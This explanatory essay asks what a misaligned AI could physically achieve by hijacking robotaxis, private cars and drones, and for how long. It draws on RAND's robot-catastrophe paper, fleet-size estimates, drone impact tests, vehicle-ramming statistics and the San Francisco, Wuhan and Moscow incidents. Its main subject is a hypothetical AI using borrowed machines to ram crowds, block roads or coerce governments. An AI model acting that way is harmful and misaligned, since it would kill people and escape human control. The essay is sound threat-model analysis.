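# What hijacked civilian vehicles and drones could physically do, and for how long

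## What it means to borrow civilian machines as physical force

A misaligned AI is one that pursues aims its makers and users did not intend. It would run on computers and have no body. But many cars, taxis, drones and household robots now connect to computer networks, and some can move with nobody aboard. An AI that broke into the systems that run them might be able to push, block or watch things with machines that belong to others. No AI has done this. The evidence about what would happen comes from accidents, outages and attacks by people, none of which quite matches this case.

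Hijacking a machine means making it move or act as the intruder wants. Disabling it takes less control because the intruder only has to stop it from working, though a disabled car in a traffic lane is still an obstacle. A borrowed platform is a vehicle, drone or robot that belongs to someone else and that an intruder uses as physical force. The cyber window is the time from when an intruder first uses its access until defenders cut that access off. Follow-on force is physical force that turns the temporary effect of a cyberattack into a lasting gain. This idea comes from an argument about war between states, and it explains why an attacker might want hijacked machines.

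### Why a cyberattack needs force behind it

Around 2012, American officials were warning of a "cyber-Pearl Harbor", a surprise attack over the internet that would cripple the country. In *The Myth of Cyberwar*, the political scientist Erik Gartzke (2013) replied that they focused on what an attacker could do and neglected what it would gain. He points out that pedestrians walk in front of stopped cars every day, though the drivers could kill them by tapping the accelerator. People often have the means to harm others but seldom use it, because they would seldom gain anything.

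On his account, force serves political ends in two ways. One is punishment, actual or threatened, to change an enemy's behavior. The other is conquest, which means taking and holding people, land or resources.

Punishment works only if the harm is large and durable, and Gartzke expects that most harm done over the internet will not stay large for long. He grants that shutting down a power grid or closing airports could be tremendously costly. But the victim will repair most such damage quickly and fairly cheaply, and yielding would not recover what it lost in the meantime, so it has little reason to yield. The attack also shows the victim where it was weak. Gartzke calls cyber capabilities "use and lose" because even a convincing threat reveals what the defender needs to fix. Stealth aircraft, by contrast, lost little of their military value when the United States revealed them. If the attacker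 stays hidden, the victim also has nobody to surrender to.

Cyberattacks are also poorly suited to conquest, because an intruder in a network doesn't hold territory. A cyberattack can make an opponent easier to beat by disrupting its communications or supplies, but troops have to attack before the disruption ends. Gartzke compares this to the artillery barrages of the First World War, which cleared enemy trenches but still needed infantry to follow. He also imagines that the Japanese planes at Pearl Harbor had carried bombs that disabled American ships for only hours, days or perhaps weeks. Japan would have brought on a total war without much delaying the American response, and the raid would have made sense only as cover for an invasion of the American mainland, which Japan never seriously planned. Gartzke argues that cyberattacks resemble these imaginary bombs, so they should appeal most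 to states that already have strong armies and do little for weak challengers.

Gartzke's argument draws on the history of war, doesn't measure how fast victims recover, and was made with states and armed groups in mind. It also fits disabling better than hijacking, because a power cut is temporary but a death caused by a hijacked car is permanent. That weakens one premise but doesn't overturn the conclusion, since permanent harm doesn't necessarily bring lasting advantage. The actual Pearl Harbor raid also did permanent damage, and by Gartzke's account it mobilized American opinion for the war that Japan lost. A more serious gap is that an AI might not want concessions or territory. If it needed only a few hours of disorder to finish something else, temporary effects could be enough.

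### Why hijacked machines look like an answer

By this reasoning, a misaligned AI would be among the worst-placed cyberattackers. It might be very good at breaking into networks, but it would have no infantry. Borrowed civilian machines seem to solve this problem, because a single break-in could supply both the disruption and the follow-on force.

*Averting a Robot Catastrophe* (Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues, 2025), from the American research organization RAND, gives the fullest statement of the worry. It uses "robot" broadly, for self-driving cars, drones, and household and business machines, and describes these as the arms and legs of a body whose brain could be an AI. Vermeer and colleagues warn that millions of robots may be "a software update away" from serving an adversary. They argue that because a robot is a computer that controls moving parts, whoever controls the computer may control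 the movement. Many robots may share one vulnerability. An artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as an AI able to do any intellectual task a human can, might find such flaws more readily than people do and then direct a great many machines at once.

Vermeer and colleagues sort the possible results by kind of attacker and by severity, which runs from intimidation through violence and considerable damage to catastrophe. Individuals might stalk or extort people and, at the extreme, might cause a mass-casualty event, but the catastrophic level is blank for them. Organized groups might manage several such events. Hostile states are the only attackers for which Vermeer and colleagues list something like general warfare, with people, AI and robots fighting on the same side. In the text, they also put misaligned AGI in that top class. RAND has explored this idea too, in an exercise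 called Robot Insurgency.

The paper argues from plausibility and reports no experiments. It does not estimate how likely any of these levels is or how long an attack would last. Its worst cases depend on robots that are highly mobile, can handle objects dexterously and have enough onboard computing to run a powerful AI. They also depend on an attacker redirecting large numbers of these robots before the authorities regain control. Robotaxis, or driverless taxis, are mobile but have no hands to manipulate objects. The paper also says that the benefits of robots will probably outweigh the risks in most settings.

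The analogy with infantry is also imperfect, because an army remains in the field after defenders repair a telephone exchange. An intruder controls borrowed machines only through the access gained in the break-in, so if defenders cut that access, the disruption and the follow-on force may end together. Whether they must end together is the hardest question about borrowed force, and the answer depends partly on how many machines there would be at the start.

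### From machines sold to machines usable

Vermeer and colleagues compare the number of robots in the world with the size of the US government's civilian and military workforce, and conclude that the machines will vastly outnumber the officials who are supposed to oversee them. Their total combines market data on mobile robots with sales of autonomous vehicles and drones. This counts the machines that companies have sold or expect to sell, and an intruder could use only some of them.

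A machine counts as force at a given moment only if it works, is online, accepts commands to move, is switched on, has energy in its battery or tank, and is close enough to where it would matter. Because a machine must meet all these conditions at once, the usable share of machines is the product of the fractions that meet each one.

The early conditions rule out most private cars. Electronics Media's *Connected Car Forecast* puts the number of cars with a built-in cellular link at 362 million in 2024, about a fifth of all cars on the road. The analyst firm Berg Insight, whose figures I-Connect007 published, counted only 338 million active connections at the end of 2025, possibly because it leaves out cars whose link has gone inactive. Transforma Insights (2026) gives 876 million connected vehicles for 2025, about 2.6 times Berg's figure, so the two firms are probably counting different things.

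None of these totals shows how many cars accept remote commands to move. In many cars, the remote link lets the owner unlock the doors or find the car but cannot control the steering or accelerator. An intruder with access only to that link would know where the car was and could perhaps open it. An over-the-air update, meaning new software sent to a machine through its network connection, can sometimes give a car new functions, and RAND's phrase about a software update refers to this possibility. But an update cannot add a steering motor to a car that lacks one. Private cars also spend most of the day parked and switched off, wherever their owners left them.

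Robotaxis meet far more of the conditions because they are designed to drive with no one at the wheel. Waymo, the leading operator in the United States, drove 33.3 million miles in California in the third quarter of 2026, 47.9% of them without a rider, according to the regulator's data in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). The cars are online while operating, and the company keeps them charged.

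Self-driving vehicles still rely on remote assistance, in which staff advise or instruct a vehicle when its software can't reliably work out what to do. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that Waymo has about 70 agents on duty at any time for some 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. Interaksyon's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* reports the company's statement that only one U.S. team, which handles crashes and safety incidents, could move a stopped vehicle. Remote assistance therefore gives staff much less control than remote driving would.

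All seven companies that Senator Markey's office questioned in 2026 refused to disclose how often their remote staff help the cars. But California data show that Waymo cars made 161,824 remote assistance stops in the third quarter, as Hubbard reports, or 4.9 per 1,000 miles (about one every 200 miles). An intruder who shut out the staff would have to do their job or lose cars as they got stuck. This might not matter much in a short cyber window, since many cars would not yet have needed help. The rate comes from ordinary taxi work, though, and nobody knows what it would be for cars that someone was driving against their normal rules.

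For drones and household robots, the narrowing has to rest on how the machines work rather than on survey data. A hobbyist's drone sits on a shelf most of the time, switched off and often with its battery out, and no network command can put the battery back. The number of such drones sold is therefore a very poor guide to how many could fly at any given hour. Drones kept in charging docks, which are housings that let them take off, return and recharge with no person on the spot, are normally powered and ready. There are presumably far fewer of these, and their owners are mostly organizations that keep track of them.

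A robot vacuum cleaner is often online and charged, and it is built to move on command, but it cannot leave the home. Vermeer and colleagues write that a hacked Roomba, the best-known make, could do much less harm than a hacked humanoid robot. Humanoids have arms and legs that allow a wider range of actions, but Vermeer and colleagues describe their market as still nascent. For now, the machines that exist in very large numbers tend to fail at least one condition outright, while robotaxis, which can meet them all, exist in the thousands.

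### One fleet as an example

Waymo's fleet is a convenient case because its size is fairly well known. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), filed for a recall that Waymo decided on in June 2026, lists 3,871 vehicles, all owned by Waymo. That recall covers only cars that can drive themselves on freeways. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that two more recalls in November covered 4,488 vehicles each, apparently the entire fleet. *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (DiMauro, 2026) gives a goal of 20,000 vehicles by the end of 2027. *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026) mentions an interim goal of 8,000 by the end of 2026, which was still a long way off in November.

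The cars are spread over more than a dozen metropolitan areas. Of at least 3,800 in all, more than 1,200 are in the San Francisco region and more than 900 in Los Angeles, according to a Bloomberg breakdown reproduced in September in *4 Million Trips Per Month?* (Herger, 2026).

Suppose an intruder wanted to use these cars in one part of the San Francisco region, at an average moment of the day. The table takes the conditions one at a time and marks which fractions are assumptions.

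| Condition | Fraction | Basis | Cars left |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the fleet | – | November recalls, Rivers | 4,488 |
| In the San Francisco region | 0.32 | 1,200 of 3,800, Herger; assumes the share has not changed | about 1,420 |
| On the road | 0.5 | Estimate from mileage; assumes an average speed | about 710 |
| Obeying the intruder | 0.5 | Assumed, no data | about 355 |
| Carrying enough charge | 0.9 | Assumed, no data | about 320 |
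| In the part of the region that matters | 0.1 | Assumed, no data | about 32 |

The estimate for cars on the road comes from the California mileage. Roughly 2,100 cars in San Francisco and Los Angeles drove 33.3 million miles in 92 days, or about 170 miles per car per day. At an assumed average of 15 miles an hour, each car drove for 11 to 12 hours a day, about half the time. Herger (2026), in *Waymo Depot in San Francisco On 10/07/2026*, counted about 200 cars in a single depot on a Wednesday afternoon, a sixth of the region's September fleet, which loosely fits this estimate. It was one count at one site, and it leaves out cars at any other depot.

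The result, 32 cars out of 4,488, is less than 1% of the fleet. It is not a forecast, because the last three fractions are guesses, and two of them leave something out. The fraction of cars that obeys would probably not be half, because one company runs them all on closely related software, so a break-in might well reach nearly all of them or none. The 32 is better read as the average of two outcomes, about 64 cars and none.

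The fraction of vehicles in the right place can also change, because a hijacked car can drive there. Waymo's San Francisco service area covers more than 330 square miles, according to the same Bloomberg breakdown, which means about four cars per square mile on average. Bringing them together would take time and battery charge, and Waymo could see where they were going. The fraction in the right place therefore depends on how long the cyber window stays open, although the count for the drone on the shelf stays at zero regardless.

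At 20,000 cars the same fractions would give about 140. Private cars could in principle give a far larger number. If one in a thousand of Berg Insight's 338 million connected cars accepted commands to drive, a purely illustrative fraction, 338,000 would remain before the later conditions applied. They would be scattered across the world, most of them parked, and would run software from many different manufacturers. Without a count of the cars that accept such commands, there is no sound way to do the same calculation for private cars.

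## Ramming and collisions

Ramming is the simplest thing an intruder could do with a hijacked car because it takes no hands, tools or cargo. Vermeer and colleagues mention that someone might instruct self-driving cars to cause collisions. Evidence about the harm comes from physics, crash tests and attacks by human drivers, not from any attack by an AI.

### The energy of a car and of a drone

A moving object can do damage because of its kinetic energy, which is half its mass times the square of its speed. A 0.92-kilogram drone moving at 18 meters per second (40 miles an hour) carries about 150 joules, and an 1,800-kilogram car moving at 13.9 meters per second (31 miles an hour) carries about 174,000 joules.

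The car therefore has nearly 1,200 times the energy of the drone, even though it is slower, because it is almost 2,000 times heavier. It would have to slow to about one mile an hour to carry as little energy as the drone.

These figures compare the energy the two objects carry, not the injury they cause, since neither transfers all its energy to a person it hits. Researchers have measured how much drones transfer.

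### Drones hitting people and aircraft

At the Czech Technical University in Prague, Svatý, Vrtal and colleagues dropped a steel weight on a crash-test dummy's head 30 times, with energies from 5 to about 180 joules (*Assessing transferred energy in drone impacts using rigid impactor tests*, 2026). Steel hardly deforms, so they assumed that the head absorbed most of the energy. The tests gave them a scale for interpreting drone impacts.

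Car-safety engineers use a head injury criterion that combines how sharply the head accelerates with how long the acceleration lasts, and they treat 700 as the limit. The steel weight scored 2,298 at 156 joules, while four drops of one drone model at about 150 joules scored between 245 and 450. Bending and breaking absorbed much of the drones' energy. For another model, which hit with up to 280 joules, Svatý and colleagues estimate that only about 20% of the energy reached the head. Some small, compact drones passed on around 70%, but they carried much less energy.

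Whether such an impact counts as dangerous depends partly on which rules apply. Twenty percent of 280 joules is 56 joules, which is within the 80 joules that European rules for one class of light drone allow to reach a person's head. It would exceed both thresholds, 14.9 and 33.9 joules, that American rules set for flights over people.

Formulas that predict death from kinetic energy alone can be badly wrong for drones. *Impact analysis assessment of UAS collision with a human body* (Svatý, Vrtal and colleagues, 2025) reviews 26 earlier American tests with a drone of about 1.2 kilograms. In more than 12 of them, an energy formula gave a 99% chance of death, but injury measures used in car safety showed a very low risk of skull fracture. The team's own 49 drop tests support the car-safety measures, because beyond a certain point extra energy mostly went into breaking the drone.

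Drones under 250 grams do even less, producing little reaction in the dummy's head or neck. Air resistance also limits how fast a drone can fall, whatever software it runs. For one 99-gram toy, the 2025 paper estimates a top falling speed of 7.4 to 9.2 meters per second, which gives it only 3 to 4 joules of kinetic energy.

Heavier drones pose a greater risk of injury. In *Ranges of Injury Risk Associated with Impact from Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2017), Campolettano, Bland and colleagues dropped three drone models on a dummy from 5.5 meters. The lightest, at 1.2 kilograms, gave less than a 10% risk of serious neck injury. For the heaviest, at 11 kilograms, the median risk was 70%, and it reached 100% in some drops. When they flew drones into the dummy, the highest risk of serious injury was 11.6%, but only four flights hit the head properly.

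All these tests used a standard dummy whose neck is two to four times stiffer than a human cadaver's, so they probably overstate neck injuries. But their injury scores cover only blunt force. In one flight, a piece of propeller blade broke off and lodged in the dummy's skin, and the scores did not reflect it. A single light drone could hurt someone, but the measurements give little reason to expect many deaths from its impact.

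Mississippi State University's *ASSURE Researchers have a Good Week* (2017) describes a study for the Federal Aviation Administration, the US aviation regulator, which found that drones damage planes more than birds of the same size do, because a drone's motors and batteries are solid. The researchers concluded that manufacturing standards written for bird strikes aren't adequate for drones. Still, a collision during approach is unlikely to bring down a commercial airliner, according to Aviation Week's account of the research.

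### What attacks by human drivers show

For hijacked cars, the closest comparison is attacks in which drivers deliberately hit people. *Update on Vehicle Rammings* (Jenkins and Butterworth, 2025) counts 270 such attacks worldwide from 2013 to July 2025. The attacks killed 480 people and injured 2,757, an average of 1.8 deaths and 10.2 injuries per attack. The 2016 attack in Nice accounts for 86 of the deaths, and without it the average falls to about 1.5 deaths per attack. In the United States, 85 attacks killed 56 people, less than one death per attack.

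Reuters' *Factbox-Major vehicle-ramming incidents in Germany since 2016* (2026) lists nine cases up to July 2026. The deadliest killed 12 people, including a truck driver the attacker murdered before the ramming. The latest, in Berlin, killed one person and injured at least 25, according to The National's *German police launch manhunt as one killed after van drives into crowd* (2026).

The number of attacks depends heavily on the definition. Jenkins and Butterworth leave out attacks on people the driver knew, on officials and on other vehicles. TRENDS Group's *Hostile Vehicle Attacks* uses a wider definition and analyzes nearly 800 cases. The main motive in these cases is everyday crime such as domestic violence, rather than terrorism. Nguyen and Kearns (2026), in *Vehicle-Ramming Incidents at U.S. Event Venues*, review only 17 high-profile American incidents over 56 years, 41% of them in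 the last decade. Average casualty figures may also be too high, because attacks that hurt few people often get little press coverage and researchers can miss them more easily.

Ramming attacks are short. *Factors Associated with the Number of Injured and Fatalities in Motor Vehicle Incidents* (Valiño, Castro-Delgado and colleagues, 2024) studied 46 attacks between 2000 and 2021 that each killed or injured at least five people. Nearly half of the vehicles traveled less than 70 meters, which takes about 5 seconds at a steady 31 miles an hour. At the same speed, the 500 meters that 74% of the vehicles stayed under takes about 36 seconds, and the longest run, 2,260 meters, takes just under 3 minutes. Real vehicles slow down and swerve, so the actual times were probably somewhat longer. The attack in Nice lasted a little over four minutes.

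These were also the more serious cases, since the study required five casualties. It excluded attacks in which the driver used a second weapon, and those attacks might have lasted longer.

A human attack usually ends when the vehicle crashes or stops, or when police reach the driver. Jenkins and Butterworth found that 96 of 350 attackers died, about 27%. They suggest that the risk of death may help explain why ramming has not spread as fast as airline hijacking did around 1970. An AI using someone else's car would not face that risk, so the rarity of human attacks is weak evidence of how often an AI might try. Police would also have no driver to arrest or shoot, so the attack would have to end in some other way, such as a crash, a barrier, a mechanical failure or the AI losing access to the car.

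### Why ramming uses up the vehicle

A collision damages the vehicle as well as whatever it hits. A car may lose a wheel, leak coolant or get stuck on debris. A self-driving car can also lose the cameras and other sensors it depends on, many of which are mounted on the outside. Some vehicles keep going after the first impact, as the longer distances show, but a vehicle is usually limited to one run. By then it is probably wrecked or surrounded, and people nearby know what it has done.

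The intruder would lose the car in a ramming but might still have access to others, whereas a human attacker rarely gets a second chance. Ramming is therefore limited by the number of usable machines, unlike, for example, watching people through cameras, where the same machine can keep working.

Several cars at once would multiply the harm without making each attack longer. Ten simultaneous attacks at the average for human drivers would kill 18 people, and if each lasted a few minutes, all ten would end within minutes. The figure of 18 is only an illustration, because the average comes from drivers who meant to hurt people and were physically able to, and a hijacked car might fail much more often.

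### Brakes, speed limits and barriers

Many newer cars have automatic emergency braking, which uses sensors to detect something ahead and brakes without waiting for the driver. Avoiding people is a central task of a robotaxi's driving software. Braking helps even when it comes too late to prevent a collision, because energy depends on the square of the speed, so a car that slows to half its speed has a quarter of the energy. Software that caps the speed of a car or drone reduces the harm for the same reason.

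How much these protections would help in a hijacking depends on what the intruder controls. If the intruder could only change a car's destination, or had only the powers of Waymo's remote assistance staff, the car's own software would still drive and brake for pedestrians. The intruder could send cars to the wrong places but would have trouble making them ram anything.

If the intruder controlled the driving software itself, nobody could rely on it to brake or keep to a speed limit. Protections running on a separate computer that the intruder had not reached might still work, though this probably varies between manufacturers. The size of the threat depends heavily on which of the two cases applies, and claims that an AI could "take over" a fleet leave this unclear.

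A fixed steel post stops or slows a car the same way whether a person, the maker's software or an intruder is driving. Jenkins and Butterworth judge it effective to keep vehicles out of places where crowds gather. But barriers protect only the places where they are installed, and they can't go everywhere because ordinary traffic needs open streets.

None of this prevents accidents around stopped cars. In Wuhan, other vehicles ran into stalled robotaxis.

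### Mass casualties without control

Hijacked cars could kill many people. One truck with a human driver killed 86, and a hijacked truck could physically do the same. But to serve as a follow-on force, hijacked machines would have to do more than kill people. They would have to hold something or make someone give in.

After a car has rammed something, it can at most block the way until people remove it. It cannot control a crossroads as soldiers can, because soldiers can stay there, decide who may pass and react when someone challenges them.

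Forcing a government to give in is harder to rule out, because deaths are permanent and so meet Gartzke's condition that the harm must last. But a government would have reason to yield only if it expected more attacks and believed a concession would prevent them.

Airline hijackers had leverage because their passengers were still alive, and the authorities could save them by making a deal. Jenkins and Butterworth count 303 hijackings from 1968 to 1972. In the late 1960s, hijackers often received asylum or a quick release, and airlines told their crews to comply. A driver who has already rammed a crowd has nothing comparable to offer.

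An intruder with access to more cars might have more leverage, because it could threaten to use them. The threat would work only while the access lasted, and carrying it out once would give the operator a strong reason to shut down the whole fleet. Airline hijackings also led to countermeasures, though slowly. The United States introduced screening of all passengers in January 1973, and hijackings declined steeply. A government also couldn't easily tell whether a concession would prevent an attack, particularly if it did not know who or what was making the demand.

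The effects of a ramming outlast the attack. Valiño and colleagues report that after the 2016 attack in Berlin, one hospital activated its emergency plan at the highest level but received only four patients. Reuters reports that the German attacks led to repeated security alerts around public gatherings. These effects might be useful to an AI that needed only a distraction.

Jenkins and Butterworth also find that attacks come in clusters, apparently because one inspires another. A ramming by hijacked cars might therefore lead other people to carry out further attacks after the AI had lost its access. Those people would act for their own reasons, and the AI would not control where they attacked or when they stopped.

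## Blocking roads with stopped vehicles

A car stopped in a traffic lane can do harm without hitting anything. It obstructs traffic until someone moves it, even if its battery is flat and it has no network connection. An attacker therefore only has to disable the car to block the road, and the effect can last longer than ramming.

Road blocking is the best-measured effect, because robotaxis have stopped in large numbers in two cities. A power cut caused the stoppage in San Francisco, and police blamed a system failure for the one in Wuhan, in central China. Nobody has reported that either was a hack. Hackers did cause a traffic jam in Moscow in 2022, but they used taxis with human drivers.

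### Why robotaxis stop in the road

A human driver usually pulls over when the car develops a fault, and the makers of self-driving cars have to program an equivalent. In a minimal-risk stop, a self-driving vehicle is programmed to halt after a fault or a lost connection, because a stationary car is usually less dangerous than a moving one whose sensors or software have failed.

Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that robotaxis also generally stop when their software can't determine what to do, and then request remote assistance. Normally an answer comes quickly and the car drives on, but it stays where it is if no answer comes.

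It is debatable whether stopping in the middle of a lane should count as "minimal risk". In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Bryant Walker Smith writes that he has pushed for four years to add a minimum requirement to the term in SAE J3016, the engineering standard that defines levels of driving automation. He thinks the San Francisco jams show why it is needed. A level 4 car needs no human driver under the conditions it was built for. Smith puts a car at that level if it keeps moving safely while it waits for help, or reaches a proper minimal-risk condition, and he contrasts this with a car that simply pauses.

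These stops also complicate the response to a hijacking. If defenders cut a hijacked fleet's connection, they might end the intruder's control but also leave cars stopped in the road.

### The San Francisco blackout

On Saturday, December 20, 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask remote staff to confirm that it is safe to cross and wait for the reply. In a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxis, Waymo (2026) said the cars had no notable trouble for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m., requests began to far exceed their usual number, replies slowed, and some cars stood waiting at dark intersections. At about 5:55 p.m., the company suspended its service and hurried to park its cars or call them back to the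 depot.

Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the outage also knocked out cellular networks, and it presents the event as a case of robotaxis losing contact with their remote staff. Waymo's filing instead describes a backlog of requests. Koopman's assessment fits the backlog better, since he told Fortune that he saw no sign of a software failure in the cars, but an "operational management failure" at the company. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that Waymo told city officials its cars had crossed 7,000 dark intersections without incident.

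At some point between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars operated in the affected area. They had 1,593 stoppage events, an average of nearly two per car. A stoppage event is a stop of two minutes or more in which the car cannot proceed without outside help.

Some accounts report the number of stops as the number of cars. The county's transportation authority writes that "over 1500 Waymo robotaxis" stalled (SFCTA 2026), and KQED gives the same figure. Only 829 cars were there, so this can't be right, and it nearly doubles the number of possible obstacles.

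The count of 1,593 may overstate the blackout's effect. Waymo says it includes stops with other causes, such as heavy traffic and erratic drivers, and that only a manual review of each stop could confirm whether the car needed help. The company has an interest in a low number, but its cars did make about 1,760 remote assistance stops a day in California in the third quarter of 2026. If the two counts use similar definitions, the blackout produced nearly as many stops in 11 hours in part of one city as the whole state had in an average day that quarter.

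More than 96% of the stoppage events ended when the car drove on by itself. In the rest, someone had to retrieve the car. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which the agency filed with the regulator on behalf of the city's police, fire and emergency departments as well, reports up to 64 of these manual retrievals. A Waymo spokesperson told KQED that the company's own roadside crews or tow trucks retrieved 62 cars and that first responders had to move two. According to city records, first responders moved a car in at least four cases. Some of the retrieved cars had parked out of the way of traffic, so fewer than 64 may have been blocking the road when they were retrieved.

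Waymo did not disclose the most important number, how long the stops lasted, though the regulator had asked for it. The city cannot see the company's confidential reports. At a hearing in March 2026, the company's representatives again declined to say how long disabled cars had obstructed traffic, according to SFCTA.

Without the durations, nobody outside the company can work out how many cars were standing still at once. The average is the number of stops times their average length, divided by the length of the period. If, for illustration, the average stop lasted 10 minutes, an average of about 24 cars were standing still at any moment during those 11 hours. If it lasted 30 minutes, the average was about 72. The real number must have been higher in the early evening and lower at noon.

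### What the stopped cars delayed

The city recorded 42 separate incidents with self-driving cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A quarter of the reports mentioned more than one car. In seven incidents, stopped Waymo cars blocked the city's buses or other transit vehicles, delaying one of them by 41 minutes. SFMTA believes there were many more incidents, which staff were too busy to record.

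These reports peaked between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended its service. Some people may have reported incidents late. But suspending a taxi service only prevents new trips, and cars already stuck in traffic stay there until they receive a response or someone retrieves them.

The fire department's dispatch records show that a Waymo car got in the way in three emergencies. A disabled car blocked an ambulance, whose crew called Waymo's hotline at 5:28 p.m. to have it moved and again at 5:55 p.m. The ambulance arrived 40 minutes late. At the burning substation, firefighters had to move a Waymo car to make room for other crews. At another fire, the first crew arrived within four minutes, but a Waymo car blocked another crew. A dispatcher was still on hold with the company 21 minutes after the city first told operators to keep their cars out of the area.

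Between about 3 and 8 p.m., dispatchers called the hotline 31 times and spent 2 hours and 36 minutes on these calls, mostly on hold. One dispatcher stayed on the line for 53 minutes. The dispatchers also answer 911 calls, and they received about 40% more of them than on an average day. The hotline had also failed in a smaller event on June 8, 2025, when five calls totaling 38 minutes brought no effective response, so the scale of the blackout doesn't fully explain the delays.

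A stopped robotaxi takes up responders' time partly because it has no driver whom a firefighter can tell to back up. According to SFMTA, firefighters first try hand signals, then try to talk to the company through the car's outside speaker and microphone. If the company can't move the car remotely, it may release control so that a firefighter can drive it away. Delays are common on ordinary days too. Wilkins (2026), in *Waymos Are a Huge Drain on Public Resources, Government Data Shows*, reports that the city traffic center's calls to Waymo about stalled cars have averaged about 20 minutes since 2024.

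From July 1, 2026, a California law required operators to have a phone line on which first responders can reach a person within 30 seconds. Waymo set up automatic alerts for surges in requests, and it can now mark a region as blacked out so that its cars ask for help less often. These changes make a repeat of the blackout jams less likely, but they depend on Waymo controlling its cars.

The city warns that the cars' effects are hard to separate from the blackout's. Calls to the fire department were 58% above average that day, and traffic signals without power would have slowed traffic anyway. On a normal day, the same number of stopped cars would probably have caused shorter delays. The blackout is still good evidence that a fairly small number of stopped cars can delay particular emergency crews by tens of minutes, but it provides no evidence that they could stop traffic across a whole city.

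### The Wuhan outage

The cars in Wuhan stopped together, rather than over many hours as in San Francisco, which is closer to what a mass disabling would look like. Cars of Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of the Chinese internet company Baidu, began to stall on the city's roads at 8:57 p.m. on March 31, 2026 (Caixin Global, 2026). Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026) reports a traffic police officer's estimate of 100 or more cars. *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), published 100 days later by the Chinese technology site 凤凰网科技, gives 80 to 100. Apollo Go had more than 1,000 cars in Wuhan, so perhaps a tenth of the fleet stopped in traffic. It is not public whether the others were off the road at the time or kept driving.

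Many of the cars stopped on ring roads and other main roads, and Gioino (2026) mentions overpasses and elevated roads. The doors opened normally, but some passengers didn't dare to get out into heavy traffic and called the police instead. Some stayed inside for nearly two hours.

One passenger, Lu Guanggu, said his car stopped on an elevated part of the Third Ring Road and a trip of about 20 minutes took almost two hours, according to *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*, a report in the Chinese outlet Jiemian (Wang, 2026). Customer service did not answer. After half an hour he heard a recording attributing the stop to a "network issue", and the car pulled off the main carriageway only after its emergency system responded. Another passenger waited about 10 minutes, pressed the emergency button, reached an agent within seconds, got out and walked away, according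 to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026).

Wang mentions online videos of stalled robotaxis that other vehicles had hit from behind, and 凤凰网科技 reports several such crashes, in which drivers could not avoid the stopped cars in time. Caixin Global calls the collisions minor, and the police said that nobody was hurt. Still, cars that stop suddenly on fast roads are dangerous even if nobody aims them at anything.

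The most likely cause is a lost connection. 凤凰网科技 states that the cars lost contact with Baidu's cloud platform, which triggered their minimal-risk stop. Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University in Shanghai, told Jiemian that a communication failure was more likely than a failure of the driving software. But Baidu had still not published the cause by September. By then, FintecDaily reports, the service had returned to only part of the city after about four months off the road. The public evidence therefore suggests that the cars were not hacked, but it does not rule that out.

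If a lost connection was the cause, the cars stopped in traffic because of how Baidu had programmed them, and Baidu could program them differently. Zhu said the cars should ideally pull over to the roadside. A draft of a mandatory Chinese safety standard, finished in June 2026, would require self-driving systems to respond reasonably on their own when communication is unstable or remote assistance fails. Cars that reliably pulled over would block far fewer lanes when defenders cut their connection. But an intruder who controlled the driving software might be able to switch this behavior off.

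The Wuhan cars also did not close every road they stopped on. Lu stayed in his car because heavy traffic was still passing it. A car blocking one lane of a wide road slows traffic, but stopping traffic completely takes several cars side by side.

### False orders in Moscow

On September 1, 2022, hackers broke into the app of Yandex Taxi, a large Russian ride-hailing service, and sent dozens of drivers to the same address on a major road into central Moscow. The fake orders kept the drivers in traffic jams for about 40 minutes, according to a company statement in TaxiPoint. Newsweek reports that Yandex confirmed the attack and said it had fixed the flaw the attackers used. Nobody claimed responsibility.

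The hackers caused a traffic jam by tricking drivers into going to the same place, without hijacking or disabling any car. Because the cars still worked, the jam could clear once the drivers realized that no passengers were waiting. Robotaxis might not detect that the same orders were false, though their operator could cancel the orders from one place.

### A model of many disabled cars

The Wuhan outage involved about 100 cars, so researchers have to use models to estimate the effect of thousands. *Cyber-physical risks of hacked Internet-connected vehicles* (Vivek, Yanni and colleagues, 2019) assumes that some share of cars suddenly stops at random places and stays there. It does not address how anyone would carry out the hack.

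The first simulations used a straight three-lane road where working cars could change lanes to pass disabled ones. Traffic stopped completely in about 85% of them, but that figure doesn't predict how often real traffic would stop, because the simulations ranged from no cars disabled to all cars disabled. Whether traffic stopped depended on the density of disabled cars and hardly at all on the number of other cars. It stopped when disabled cars happened to line up across all three lanes.

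From this Vivek and colleagues derived a formula for the probability P that disabled cars completely block a road:

P = 1 − [1 − (s/L)^(k−1) × (2 − s/L)^(k−1)]^((L × ρ)^k)

Here k is the number of lanes, L is the length of the road, and ρ is the number of disabled cars per kilometer in each lane. The distance s is the smallest center-to-center distance, measured along the road, between two stopped cars in neighboring lanes that still lets a third car pass between them. Vivek and colleagues set s at 14 meters, twice the space that a car takes up in dense traffic.

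Suppose two cars in neighboring lanes stop at random points on a road of length L = 1 kilometer. They block both lanes if they are less than s = 14 meters apart, and the chance of this is (s/L) × (2 − s/L) = 0.014 × 1.986, or about 2.8%. On a road with k lanes, each car must line up with the one in the next lane, so the formula raises this chance to the power k − 1. Each lane has L × ρ disabled cars, so there are (L × ρ)^k ways to pick one car from every lane. The road stays open only if none of these combinations blocks it.

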